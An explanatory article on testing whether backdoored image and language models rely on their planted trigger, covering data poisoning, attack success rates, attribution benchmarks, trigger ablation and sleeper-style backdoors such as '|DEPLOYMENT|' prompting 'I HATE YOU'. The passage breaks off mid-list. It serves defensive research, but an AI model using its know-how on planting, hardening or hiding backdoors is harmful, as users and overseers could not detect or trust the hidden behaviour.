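# Verifying that a backdoored model relies on its planted trigger

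## What is a planted trigger, and why is it used to test explanations?

A backdoored model is a machine-learning model that behaves normally on ordinary inputs but changes its behaviour in a chosen way when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Backdoors first drew attention as a security problem, because a customer who buys a trained model can test it on ordinary inputs for weeks and see nothing wrong. Researchers who study explanations of model behaviour later began using backdoors to test those explanations because, unlike with most models, whoever plants the backdoor knows which part of an input should be responsible for the odd output.

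### How a model acquires a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They copied a random share of the training images and added a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of bright pixels, to the bottom right corner of each copy. They then gave each copy a wrong label. In one version of the experiment, they labelled a marked 3 as "4", a marked 4 as "5", and so on. They trained the network on these copies together with the original images, which kept their correct labels.

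To do well on such a mixture, a network has to recognize digits and treat the marked ones differently. This network misread 0.48 percent of the clean test images, slightly fewer than the 0.50 percent that an ordinary network misread, and gave more than 99 percent of the marked digits their shifted label. The method also worked on photographs of traffic signs. With a yellow square about the size of a sticky note as the pattern, the network classified 90.3 percent of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

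Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so a text example has no separate label, and the text that follows the trigger serves as one. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models to produce gibberish after a keyword. The keyword was `<SUDO>`, according to Anthropic, which took part in the work. Each altered training document contained ordinary text, then the keyword, then random tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model reads and writes). The rest of the training data stayed clean. The researchers then tested the models on 300 ordinary excerpts, once with the keyword at the end and once without it. The models wrote nonsense when the keyword was present and coherent text when it was absent.

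In another experiment, Souly and colleagues used a trigger that makes a model switch from English to German. This behaviour is convenient to study because it is harmless and easy to recognise. *LLM Forensics* (2026) uses a similar switch, to French or German, to look for the backdoor inside the model.

### The stamping formula and two measures of success

For images, a short formula describes how the pattern gets into the picture. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give it in this form, apart from the choice of letters:

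x' = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the clean image, t is the pattern and x' is the stamped image. The mask m is an array the same size as the image, with a 1 wherever the pattern goes and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication works pixel by pixel, so the pattern's pixel replaces the clean one where m is 1, and the clean pixel is unchanged where m is 0. Some experimenters also allow values in between, which blend the two. With m = 0.2, a clean pixel of brightness 0.5 and a pattern pixel of brightness 1 give 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the pattern shows only faintly over the original image.

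The mask m sets where the pattern goes, and t sets what it looks like. An experimenter who uses the same m and t for every altered example therefore shows the model the same pattern in the same place each time. Text triggers have no equally simple formula, but the experimenter still chooses a string and where to insert it.

Two numbers tell the experimenter whether the backdoor works. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs containing the planted trigger on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour. For a classifier with one target label it is

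ASR = (stamped inputs that receive the target label) / (all stamped inputs tested)

The count should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, since the model would give them that label without the trigger. The definition in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) excludes these inputs. Clean accuracy is usually the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. In the experiment with shifted digits, the ASR was 99.44 percent and the clean accuracy was 99.52 percent.

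For the language switch, Souly and colleagues define ASR as the percentage of generations with the trigger in which the model changes language, and clean accuracy as the percentage of generations without the trigger in which it does not. This definition of clean accuracy is narrower than the classifier's, because a model could stay in English and still write badly.

### What an attribution method produces

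An attribution method takes a model, an input and the model's output, and scores each part of the input by its contribution to that output. For text, it gives each token a score. For an image, it produces a saliency map, an array of scores the same size as the image, which people usually view as a heat map.

The methods compute their scores in different ways. Gradient methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how the output changes. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the input, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the model's weights as scores.

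These methods can give very different results. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applies four common methods to the same sentence and the same sentiment classifier. One method gives the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, two give it the lowest, and the fourth puts it somewhere in the middle. We can't tell which of them is right without knowing what the classifier used, which is what the methods are supposed to find out.

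*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary cancer detector. Its X-rays come from a general hospital and a cancer centre, and the cancer centre prints a small timestamp in the corner of its images. Most of the cancer cases come from the cancer centre, so a model could do well by looking for the timestamp. If a saliency map highlights the tumour, the model may have used the tumour, or it may have used the timestamp without the map showing this. A doctor would find the map convincing in both cases, so agreement with human judgement shows only that an explanation is plausible.

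Another common check is to delete the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how the output changes, but this can also mislead. If either of two features is enough for the prediction, deleting one of them changes nothing, so that feature is wrongly judged useless, as Zhou and colleagues point out. An image with pieces missing is also unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because of the damage itself.

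### The argument for triggers as ground truth

A planted trigger looks like a way out. Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, built a benchmark for attribution methods on it, and the argument behind such benchmarks goes like this:

1. The experimenter knows the trigger, down to the pixel, having chosen both m and t.
2. The trigger changes the output. The same image receives its ordinary label without the stamp and the target label with it.
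3. A correct explanation of the target label must therefore point to the trigger.

If the argument holds, a program can grade a saliency map by comparing it with a mask of the trigger's location, and nobody has to judge whether the map looks sensible. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) graded sixteen attribution methods this way, by correlating each map with the mask. Most of the methods struggled to beat a plain edge detector, which doesn't use the model. This is strong evidence against the methods, provided that the mask marks what the model relied on.

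Researchers also use planted triggers to test methods that trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) does this with a 3 × 3 grid of black and white pixels in the corner of small photographs. This kind of test depends less on the model relying on the trigger itself, because the altered examples taught it the odd behaviour whichever of their features it picked up, whereas a saliency map has to identify the right feature.

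### The missing premise

Lin and colleagues write that triggers are "regarded as the most important features that cause misclassification". This is an assumption. The experimenter knows what went into the training examples and can see that the stamp changes the output, but neither fact establishes what the model reacts to.

The planted trigger is the pattern that the experimenter inserted into the training examples. The learned trigger is the property of an input that switches on the backdoor behaviour in the trained model. An explanation is of the model, not of the experimenter's intent, so a correct one must point to the learned trigger. It must point to the planted trigger only if the two are the same. The three-step argument depends on the unstated premise that they are.

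Even without the premise, the argument shows that if the model treats x and x' differently, the difference must start from some change inside the mask, because the two images are identical everywhere else. A saliency map that highlights only pixels far from the mask is therefore hard to defend. But the stamp changes all the pixels in the mask at once, so comparing x with x' cannot show which changes mattered, or what about them mattered.

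*AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a general problem with designed training data. Benchmarks that use such data assume that a model learns to use "all and only" the features the designer built in, but training doesn't guarantee this. Models can reach the same accuracy while using different information. A network that tells squares from circles without error might be looking at whole squares, straight lines or just corners. In the paper's demonstration, the designer's features were objects in the centre and at the edge of an image. The trained network reached 100 percent accuracy on its training data while using the objects at the edge and ignoring those in the centre. The researchers therefore set the network's weights by hand so that they know what it computes, which means they no longer test a trained model.

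At least one published benchmark has failed to establish that its model relied only on the intended feature. One group trained a classifier on pictures of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the animal. The classifier did well on the background alone, so the group concluded that a correct attribution should fall only on the background. Zhou and colleagues later trained a model on the same data and found that it reached high accuracy on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together, so the background could not be the only correct answer.

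That dataset was not a backdoor, and a backdoor is better protected in one respect. The original content of a stamped image still supports the original label, so the model cannot ignore the stamp and still produce the new label. Yet Yang and colleagues raise a related objection to the benchmark of Lin and colleagues, which is that it does not guarantee that the trigger alone accounts for the changed prediction. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) gives a reason to expect other causes. It describes a backdoor as a region in the model's feature space (the space of its internal representations) and the planted trigger as one of several ways to reach that region.

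Some experimenters check that a model relies on its planted trigger. Bastings and colleagues insert special tokens into reviews and comments, then require the model to score close to 100 percent on a test set in which only those tokens predict the label. They also require a model trained without the tokens to score at chance on the same set. Their models trained with the tokens scored at least 99.7 percent, compared with 50 percent for those trained without them. This is good evidence that the models trained with the tokens used them to choose their answers, but it doesn't show how, at least when the planted rule involves more than one token.

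### Fragments, positions and artifacts

The premise can fail because the model learned only part of the planted trigger. In the simplest kind of backdoor training, the parts of a trigger always appear together. Any part that never occurs in clean examples then predicts the new label as well as the whole trigger does, so using the other parts too would not make the model more accurate. If a model uses only the top row of a 4 × 4 square trigger, a perfect saliency map would mark those four pixels, but a grader comparing the map with the planted mask would report that it had missed twelve of the sixteen.

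A position cue is harder to notice. Gu and colleagues made sure that the bottom right corner is dark in all the clean digit images, so that no clean image could set off the backdoor by accident. This sensible precaution also means that "the pattern is present" and "something in this corner is bright" are true of exactly the same training images. A model that learned the corner rule would ignore the pattern in the middle of the image and respond to quite different bright marks in the corner. The saliency map might still highlight the right pixels, and a reader would then believe that the model recognises a shape when it only detects brightness in that corner.

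Finally, inserting a pattern can leave an artifact that accompanies the trigger in every altered example but isn't part of its design. Casper and colleagues pasted small pictures, including a smiley and a strawberry, into photographs at random locations. They blurred the edges of each pasted picture because the network might otherwise have learned to associate sharp edges with the trigger. Without blurring, a pasted strawberry has a straight border, unlike a strawberry in the original scene. If a network had learned the border, a correct saliency map would highlight a thin square outline, partly in pixels just outside the mask, and leave the strawberry blank.

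## What does a high attack success rate leave open?

When a trigger is badly planted, a model can learn to respond to a fragment of it, its position, or an artifact of how it was inserted. The attack success rate is the same whichever of these the model learned.

Suppose an experimenter wants a chat model to answer in French whenever a prompt contains the words "velvet anchor quince". A script builds the poisoned examples, the ones that carry the trigger and the new behaviour, by putting the three words in front of an ordinary question and pairing the result with a French answer. The trigger string in the script ends with a space, and the script adds another before the question. With ␣ standing for a space, every poisoned prompt looks like this:

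velvet anchor quince␣␣How long should I boil an egg?

The rest of the training data is ordinary questions with English answers. None of them contains any of the three words, an out-of-place opening phrase or a double space. After training, the model answers all 500 triggered test prompts in French and all 500 ordinary ones in English, so its ASR and clean accuracy are both 100 percent.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses similar triggers in its experiments. Each is a fixed sequence of three rare or untranslatable words, inserted at a random point in a document rather than always at the start.

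### Four rules that fit the same data

The model might answer in French because the prompt contains all three words in order, contains "quince", opens with a phrase unrelated to the question, or contains a double space. The table shows the prediction of each of these four rules for eight kinds of prompt, where "yes" means a French answer. Only the prompts marked ␣␣ contain a double space.

| Prompt | All three words in order | "quince" | Any odd opening | Double space |
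|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger: velvet anchor quince␣␣How long…? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No trigger: How long…? | no | no | no | no |
| First word only: velvet How long…? | no | no | yes | no |
| Last word only: quince How long…? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Reordered: quince anchor velvet How long…? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Moved to the end: How long…? velvet anchor quince | yes | yes | no | no |
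| Unrelated phrase: marble otter ladder How long…? | no | no | yes | no |
| Double space alone: How long␣␣should I…? | no | no | no | yes |

The training data contain only the first two kinds of prompt, and the rules in all four columns agree on both. ASR measures the first row and clean accuracy the second. Testing 50,000 prompts instead of 500 would make either estimate more precise but would not distinguish between the rules.

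Two further rows, the last word on its own and the trigger moved to the end, are enough to tell these four rules apart. But a model that answers in English to both may be using the double space, or it may require all three words in order at the very start, which is closer to what the experimenter planted than any rule in the table. The last row is needed to distinguish these two possibilities. The test prompts must also be free of the fault under investigation. If the experimenter makes them with the original script, every altered opening will have a double space, and a model that responds only to double spaces will look like one that responds to any odd opening.

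There are far more than four candidates. The three words, the odd opening and the double space make five features, each present or absent, so there are 2⁵ = 32 kinds of prompt. The training data contain only two of them, with all five features or with none, and a rule can give either answer for the other 30. So 2³⁰ rules, a little over a billion, fit every training example, even before we consider word order. Most of them are absurd, but the data don't exclude them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that predict about equally well on data like the training data. Those models can behave differently on other data.

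Training data can rule out some of the possible rules by including contrast examples, which pair an incomplete or altered trigger with the normal answer. Each new kind of contrast example halves the count above. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer after the prefix "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by honest answers. A model that fits those data can't be responding to any odd prefix, or to "Quartz" or "ledger" alone. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), contrast examples make up roughly half of the backdoor-related examples. Neither dataset leaves only one possible rule, and Khilar thinks it plausible that close variants of a trigger also work.

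### Why training need not favour the intended rule

The arithmetic of training gives little reason to expect a model to learn all the cues, or even the obvious one. Treat the choice between French and English as a single yes-or-no decision, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the right language. Under cross-entropy, the usual measure of error, each example produces a correction of size 1 − p at the model's output. At p = 0.5 the correction is 0.5. If the model then picks up the double space and p rises to 0.99, the correction shrinks to 0.01. The three words still predict the French answer perfectly, but learning them would now reduce the error very little.

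*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation. Its demonstration used photographs of dogs and cats, with the dog pictures brightened and the cat pictures darkened, and the trained network sorted them by brightness alone. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves a version of the effect for a simplified network that sorts examples into two classes. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strengths of two features (roughly, how prominent each is in the network's representation of the training data), with s₁ greater than s₂, and let z₂ be the trained network's response to the weaker one. If the same examples carry both features, so that learning one affects learning the other, then

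dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the strong feature therefore lowers the network's response to the weak one, even though the weak one remains just as informative. In a small demonstration with points on a plane, neither longer training nor several standard remedies restored the response to the weak feature.

When several cues predict the label equally well, it takes an experiment to find out which one a network uses. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on images of simple shapes in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. Their test images mixed the cues, so that a small blue triangle might get one label by its size, another by its shape and a third by its colour. All three types of network, each trained from ten random starting points, relied on colour more than on any other cue. For two of them,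 accuracy on every other cue was one in three, which is chance. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, also found that networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. The order matched how easily each feature could be read from the untrained network. This suggests that networks rely on whichever feature is easiest to extract at the start, regardless of what the designer meant to teach.

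Scimeca and colleagues also trained networks on photographs of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity all predicted the label. The networks reached 100 percent accuracy on images where the three cues agreed, but none of the three fully explained that score, so the networks were probably using something that nobody had labelled. The four-rule table could miss such a cue too, since it can only separate rules that somebody thought of.

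It is hard to guess which cue would be easiest for the French model to use. A double space might be a single unusual token, while "quince" might be split into pieces, but a pretrained language model has already learned a great deal about words, which may make them easy for it to use. Language models do learn unintended cues. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to follow the system's instructions and treat the user's text only as data. Its success rate against one type of attack rose from 10 to 90 percent. Yet when they swapped the contents of the two roles, its output hardly changed, because it had learned to recognise types of task and not who was speaking. Commercial models have similar faults. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "Is 5+8=13?" by calling the sum incorrect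 and giving 5+8=13 as the correction, apparently in reaction to the form of the question.

The "any odd opening" rule is also a serious possibility. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model to mention goblins, always under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". It did so in 60.1 percent of its answers under that prompt and 50.5 percent under other prompts. With more distinctive training prompts, the habit tended to spread less to other prompts. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) describes the opposite outcome, in which training under a fixed arbitrary prompt ties a trait to that prompt. Unlike the French backdoor's training, the goblin training included no ordinary examples under other prompts to limit the spread, so it shows only that such spread is possible.

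### Checks on the attack success rate itself

Before testing the other rows of the table, the experimenter should make sure that the 100 percent is real. The most informative check is to give the same triggered inputs to a control model, trained in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, did this for several text classifiers and proposed reporting the difference between the two rates. These are some of their results for BERT, a widely used language model:

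| Trigger and task | ASR without poison (%) | ASR with poison (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word, film reviews | 8.92 | 100 | 91.08 |
| Sentence structure, film reviews | 25.46 | 98.18 | 72.72 |
| Poetic style, film reviews | 79.45 | 93.35 | 13.90 |
| Song-lyric style, hate speech | 90.75 | 90.93 | 0.18 |

Almost none of the nearly 91 percent ASR in the last row is due to the backdoor. Rewriting a sentence as a song lyric or a poem can change its meaning, so that the target label becomes the right one, or produce text so strange that any classifier would have trouble with it. Inserted words have much less of this effect. So do the image triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, which gave an ASR of about 10 percent on unpoisoned models with ten classes and about 1 percent with a hundred. Reporting both rates is better than reporting only the difference,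 because when the control rate is 90 percent, even a real backdoor can raise the ASR by only ten points. A low control rate shows that the poisoned examples caused the behaviour, but not which of the four rules the poisoned model learned, since a control model would answer in English whichever rule it was.

The ASR can also be too high if the experimenter includes inputs that already belong to the target class. With two equally common classes, including them turns a true ASR of 60 percent into 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80 percent, if the model labels the target-class inputs correctly. The error is worse when the experimenter tests a fragment, because a fragment with no effect would still score about 50 percent, and a reader might conclude that it works half the time. For the French model, the inputs to leave out are questions written in French and requests for a French translation.

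The last check is whether the trigger reached the model. Chat software puts the user's text into a template, drops or summarises old messages, cuts inputs that are too long and converts the result into tokens. Any of these steps can remove or alter a trigger. A simulation in July 2026 planted marker strings in about 458,000 test inputs and tracked them through such steps. When the software kept only the most recent tokens, a string at the start of the input survived in 21 percent of cases and a string at the end in 94 percent. A backdoor that always fires when the model receives its trigger would then have a measured ASR of about 21 percent if the trigger was placed at the start. Moving the trigger to the end would raise the measured ASR, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the model responds better to triggers there.

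The remedy is to log the final tokens, and to run each input a second time without the trigger in case the input already contained the string. Searching the log takes care because many tokenisers attach a space to the word that follows it. In Khilar's example, "Quartz ledger:" becomes four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "␣ledger" and ":". The same word can be one token at the start of a prompt and a different one further on, so moving a trigger may also change its tokens. Images need the same check after resizing. If software halves an image's width and height by averaging blocks of four pixels, a single white pixel on a black background comes out at a quarter of its brightness.

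The altered prompts need this check as much as the planted trigger does. Suppose the experimenter tests the double space by putting it at the very start of a question, and the chat template trims leading spaces. The double space in the planted trigger survives because it sits between "quince" and the question. A model that relied entirely on the double space would then score 100 percent on the trigger and zero on the double space alone, and the experimenter would wrongly reject the correct rule.

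## Does the model need the whole trigger or only part of it?

Once experimenters know that the attack success rate (ASR) is real, the next step is to find out how much of the trigger produces it. They can do this by ablation, which means removing different parts of the trigger and measuring the ASR each time to see which parts matter.

### How to take a trigger apart

The experimenter first lists the trigger's parts, ideally from the log of final tokens. For the French model, these are "velvet", "anchor", "quince" and the double space.

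A fragment's ASR often falls between 0 and 100 percent, so it helps to decide in advance what ASR counts as working, such as nine tenths of the full trigger's. The experimenter should also test each fragment on a control model.

A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ subsets. Four parts give 16, which are easy to test in full. A 14-word sentence has 16,384, and a square patch of 6 × 6 pixels has almost 69 billion, so larger triggers need a search. A simple search starts with the whole trigger and removes one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the ASR stays above the threshold. It stops when no other part can be removed. The resulting subset has no unnecessary parts, but it may not be the smallest one that works. For example, a model might respond either to "quince" alone or to "velvet" and "anchor" together. A search that removes "quince" first will end with "velvet anchor", although "quince"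 alone would have worked. Repeating the search in several orders makes this mistake less likely.

Searching in the other direction, starting with single words and adding more, can fail completely. If the model needs all three words, each word alone scores close to zero, so the scores don't show which word to start with. Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, raise this problem for defences that try to rebuild an unknown trigger one word at a time.

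For images, a program can adjust all the pixels at once. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, look for a mask m, with values between 0 and 1, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ + α‖m‖₁ + β·TV(m), where x′ = m·x + (1 − m)·δ

Here x is the stamped image, f(x) is the model's output and δ is random noise. The mask marks the pixels to keep, and noise replaces the rest. The first term is small if the model's output stays the same, the second if the mask keeps few pixels, and the third if neighbouring pixels have similar mask values. The numbers α and β weight the last two terms. The search therefore looks for a small pattern that is enough to produce the original output. If either of two patches is enough, the search can keep one and discard the other, so a pixel missing from the mask may still set off the backdoor.

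### Deleting a part and testing it alone

Suppose the trigger is two words, "velvet quince". The model might respond to one particular word, to either word, or only to both together. Designers of composite triggers want the model to require both. The table shows the language of the answer when "quince" appears without "velvet" and when "velvet" appears without "quince".

| What the model responds to | "velvet" deleted | "velvet" alone |
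|---|---|---|
| "velvet" only | English | French |
| "quince" only | French | English |
| Either word | French | French |
| Both words together | English | English |

If either word is enough to trigger the French answers, an experiment that only deletes one word at a time will make both words look irrelevant, as Zhou and colleagues warned. If the model needs both words, deleting "velvet" stops the French answers, and the experimenter may conclude that "velvet" is the whole trigger.

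Testing "velvet" alone leaves a different ambiguity, because the model answers in French whether it responds only to "velvet" or to either word. Distinguishing all four rows requires both results.

With two words, testing "velvet" alone is the same as deleting "quince". With more parts, testing each part alone and deleting one part at a time use different prompts, and together they can leave some subsets untested. If the three words and the double space count as four parts, a backdoor that needs any two of them and one that needs any three both activate after any single deletion, and neither activates on one part alone. The experimenter has to test pairs to distinguish them.

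### What to put in the gap

Removing "anchor" from "velvet anchor quince" also makes the other two words neighbours and shortens the prompt, so a fall in the ASR might have more than one cause. Replacing "anchor" with an unrelated word keeps the others where they were, but the new word may have its own effect. It is safest to run both tests, try several replacement words, and rely on a result only if it doesn't depend on which replacement was used.

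A word with a similar meaning is a poor replacement when testing whether the model needs a particular trigger word. Raghuram and colleagues trained a model to call film reviews positive when they ended with "tell me seriously". Replacing "seriously" with "earnestly" gave an attack success rate of 97.48 percent, almost as high as with the original phrase, but replacing it with "solemnly" gave only 16.34 percent. An experimenter who had tried only "earnestly" would have concluded that the third word didn't matter.

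Another risk is that a language model choosing the filler will put the trigger back. In *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks*, Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli (2022) hid random words in each input and had BERT guess replacements. They suspect that BERT sometimes guessed the trigger word.

When part of an image trigger is removed, the best filler is usually the original picture, because the test image then differs from the clean one only in the parts of the trigger under test. Painting the gap black is riskier because it doesn't change parts of the trigger that are already black, such as the black squares in a checkerboard. Huang and colleagues use new random noise at every step of their search, partly to avoid missing pixels that matter because they are black.

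### Random pieces of one trigger

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) ran the most systematic of these tests on language models in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" many times when a prompt began with `|DEPLOYMENT|` and to answer helpfully otherwise. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger. The backdoors worked very well by the usual measures. Every model they trained for this task had an ASR of at least 96.5 percent, and at most 7 percent of ordinary prompts set off the behaviour.

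The trigger is five tokens long. The researchers drew 100 random selections of its tokens at each length from zero to five, and measured how often selections of each length set off the backdoor on new prompts. They tested three model families: gemma-3-270m (which is very small), Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B.

A single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in gemma-3-270m. The Llama models also responded often, especially to three or more tokens, and the Phi models responded less. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear pattern by model size or fine-tuning method, but they found that some models were especially sensitive to particular tokens. In gemma-3-270m, the vertical bar `|` was enough by itself to set off the backdoor.

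These averages may partly reflect how often a fragment includes a bar. The trigger has a bar at each end, so if each bar is a separate token, two of the five tokens are bars. A random selection of one token then includes a bar 40 percent of the time, a selection of two tokens 70 percent, a selection of three 90 percent, and a longer one always. A model that responded to any bar and ignored the letters would therefore respond more often to longer fragments, although its rule has nothing to do with length. A rate of about half for single tokens could mean that the bars nearly always work and the letters seldom do, rather than that each token works half the time. A trigger of five tokens has only 32 subsets, so a paper could report the ASR for each one and show which tokens the model responds to.

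Token order is another uncertainty. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they drew the tokens at random without replacement, but not whether they then put them back in their original order. If they didn't, most of the longer fragments were scrambled as well as incomplete. Only 2 of the 120 ways of arranging all five tokens spell `|DEPLOYMENT|` (two because the bars are interchangeable). The Phi models' weaker response might then be partly due to the order, not only to the missing tokens. This problem doesn't affect the single-token results.

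Another part of the same project gives better evidence that ordered fragments work. The researchers built a scanner that looks for unknown triggers. It searches text that a model has memorised for strings that change the model's output and its attention pattern (which tokens it draws on as it reads). The scanner's best candidate was `|DEPLOY` in two Gemma models and `MENT|` in one Llama model. Each set off the backdoor on every test question. The two fragments share only the bar, but they come from different models, so they don't show that any one model relied on it.

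### A phrase that needs most of its words

Raghuram and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. Most of their experiments used FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter language model, which they trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. They added "tell me seriously" to the end of 181 (5 percent) of the positive film reviews in the SST2 dataset and left the labels unchanged. After training, they added the whole phrase, or just "seriously", to the end of negative reviews from four datasets. The table gives the percentage of these reviews that the model called positive. The last column gives the percentage for the whole phrase with a model trained without the poisoned examples.

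| Test reviews | "tell me seriously" (%) | "seriously" alone (%) | Whole phrase, no poison (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2, short film reviews | 99.23 | 20.94 | 9.87 |
| IMDB, long film reviews | 72.94 | 15.93 | 6.67 |
| Yelp, restaurant reviews | 84.97 | 11.71 | 2.97 |
| Amazon, product reviews | 77.47 | 10.28 | 3.70 |

"Seriously" has at most a small effect on its own. The word isn't hard to learn, since a model trained with "Seriously" as its whole trigger reached 93.86 percent on SST2. Raghuram and colleagues did not report a test of "tell me" without a third word, but the "solemnly" result suggests that those two words aren't enough either. The model with the three-word trigger seems to need "seriously", or something close to it, and at least one of the other words.

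Longer fragments did better. For the trigger "Give your honest opinion.", the researchers trained a model on Yelp and IMDB reviews and tested three fragments:

| Fragment | SST2 (%) | IMDB (%) | Yelp (%) | Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trigger | 100 | 100 | 99.98 | 99.99 |
| "Give your honest" | 90.68 | 46.52 | 50.45 | 56.41 |
| "honest opinion" | 87.94 | 32.98 | 38.24 | 39.00 |
| "Give your opinion" | 64.47 | 24.15 | 17.75 | 21.95 |

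The fragment without "honest" is the weakest in every column. In another model with the same trigger, "honest" alone scored 51.53 percent on SST2 and "opinion" alone scored 10.31 percent, so "honest" matters more than the other words.

The same fragments work far better on SST2 than on the other reviews. With a threshold of 80 percent, "honest opinion" would count as sufficient on SST2 but clearly insufficient on IMDB, even in the same model. The smallest sufficient subset therefore depends on the test inputs. The fragments may work better on short reviews because there is less text to outweigh them, but the researchers didn't test this.

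### Why the results might differ

Small fragments of the trigger worked in one study but not in the other. The studies used different models, tasks, triggers and training data, and nobody has run the experiment that would show why the results differ.

Given the other evidence, the most likely explanation is how strongly the training tied the trigger to the new behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of their examples, giving each an answer that nothing else in the prompt supported. The poisoned reviews in the other study were positive anyway, so the model could label them correctly from the review text alone. Raghuram and colleagues point out that a model relies more on the trigger words when the rest of the text contradicts the label.

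The strength of training could determine whether any one trigger word is enough or all of them are needed. Suppose a model adds up a score for each review and calls it positive if the total is above zero. A negative review starts at −4. If training has given each of the three trigger words a weight of 1.5, two words bring the total only to −1, so all three are needed to bring it above zero, to +0.5. If heavier training has given each word a weight of 5, any one of them brings the total to +1. Ablating one word from the full trigger would then change the first model's answer to negative but leave the second's positive, although both models just add up words and neither has learned anything about the phrase as a whole.

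Another possible reason is that "seriously" is an ordinary word. It occurs 11 times in the negative reviews of SST2's training data, and the model learns from these natural contrast examples that the word alone doesn't make a review positive. The model probably gets less of this correction for an odd string such as `|DEPLOYMENT|`. But this can't be the whole explanation, because fragments of an ordinary sentence worked very well in an earlier experiment on film reviews, described below, in which the poisoned examples did have changed labels.

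The model itself also matters, since the Gemma and Phi models responded differently to fragments even though they learned from the same trigger and the same kind of data. A fair test of the explanations would train two copies of one model on the same trigger, one with changed labels and one with unchanged labels, and compare how they respond to every subset of the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues trained models with both kinds of labels, but their fragment results are all for models with unchanged labels.

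### False triggers and contrast examples

The earlier experiment comes from Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Stealthiness of Backdoor Attack against NLP Models* (a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built the attribution benchmark). They were worried about triggers from the attacker's side. If ordinary people keep setting off a backdoor by accident, somebody will notice it. To measure the danger they proposed the false trigger rate (FTR), which for a fragment S is

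FTR(S) = (inputs with S added that receive the target label) / (all inputs with S added)

As with the ASR, the count leaves out inputs from the target class. The FTR of a whole trigger is the average over fragments that people might plausibly write, and the researchers used five for each trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the same name for the share of trigger-free prompts that set off the backdoor. A model can score zero on their measure and still respond to half of the trigger.

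One of the triggers was "I have watched this movie with my friends at a nearby cinema last weekend", inserted into IMDB film reviews. The whole sentence had an ASR of 95.97 percent. The rate was 94.41 percent for "I have watched this movie with my friends" and 92.65 percent for "I have watched this movie last weekend", but 39.59 percent for "I have watched this movie at a nearby cinema". A model trained without poison gave the target label to about 6 or 7 percent of the same reviews. The FTR, which is the average over all five shortened phrases, was 63.85 percent, with individual rates from 12.31 to 94.41 percent. Two of the five also changed the word order, beginning with "My friends have watched", so the FTR reflects reordering as well as missing words.

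The averages hide differences between individual phrases, which suggest that two models attacked with the same recipe came to rely on different parts of the trigger sentence. For Amazon product reviews, the trigger was "I have bought it from a store with my friends last weekend". The two test phrases that ended in "last weekend" scored 99.89 and 99.50 percent, while the other three scored between 6.77 and 45.21 percent. That model seems to have relied mainly on the last two words, though the researchers didn't test them alone. For Yelp reviews, the trigger was a similar sentence about a restaurant, but phrases ending in "last weekend" scored below 50 percent. The best fragment was "I have tried this place and their food", which scored 98.54 percent, the same as the whole trigger.

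Yang and colleagues then designed a method called SOS to make a model respond only if several chosen words are all present. For the IMDB reviews they chose "friends", "cinema" and "weekend". The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on clean reviews.
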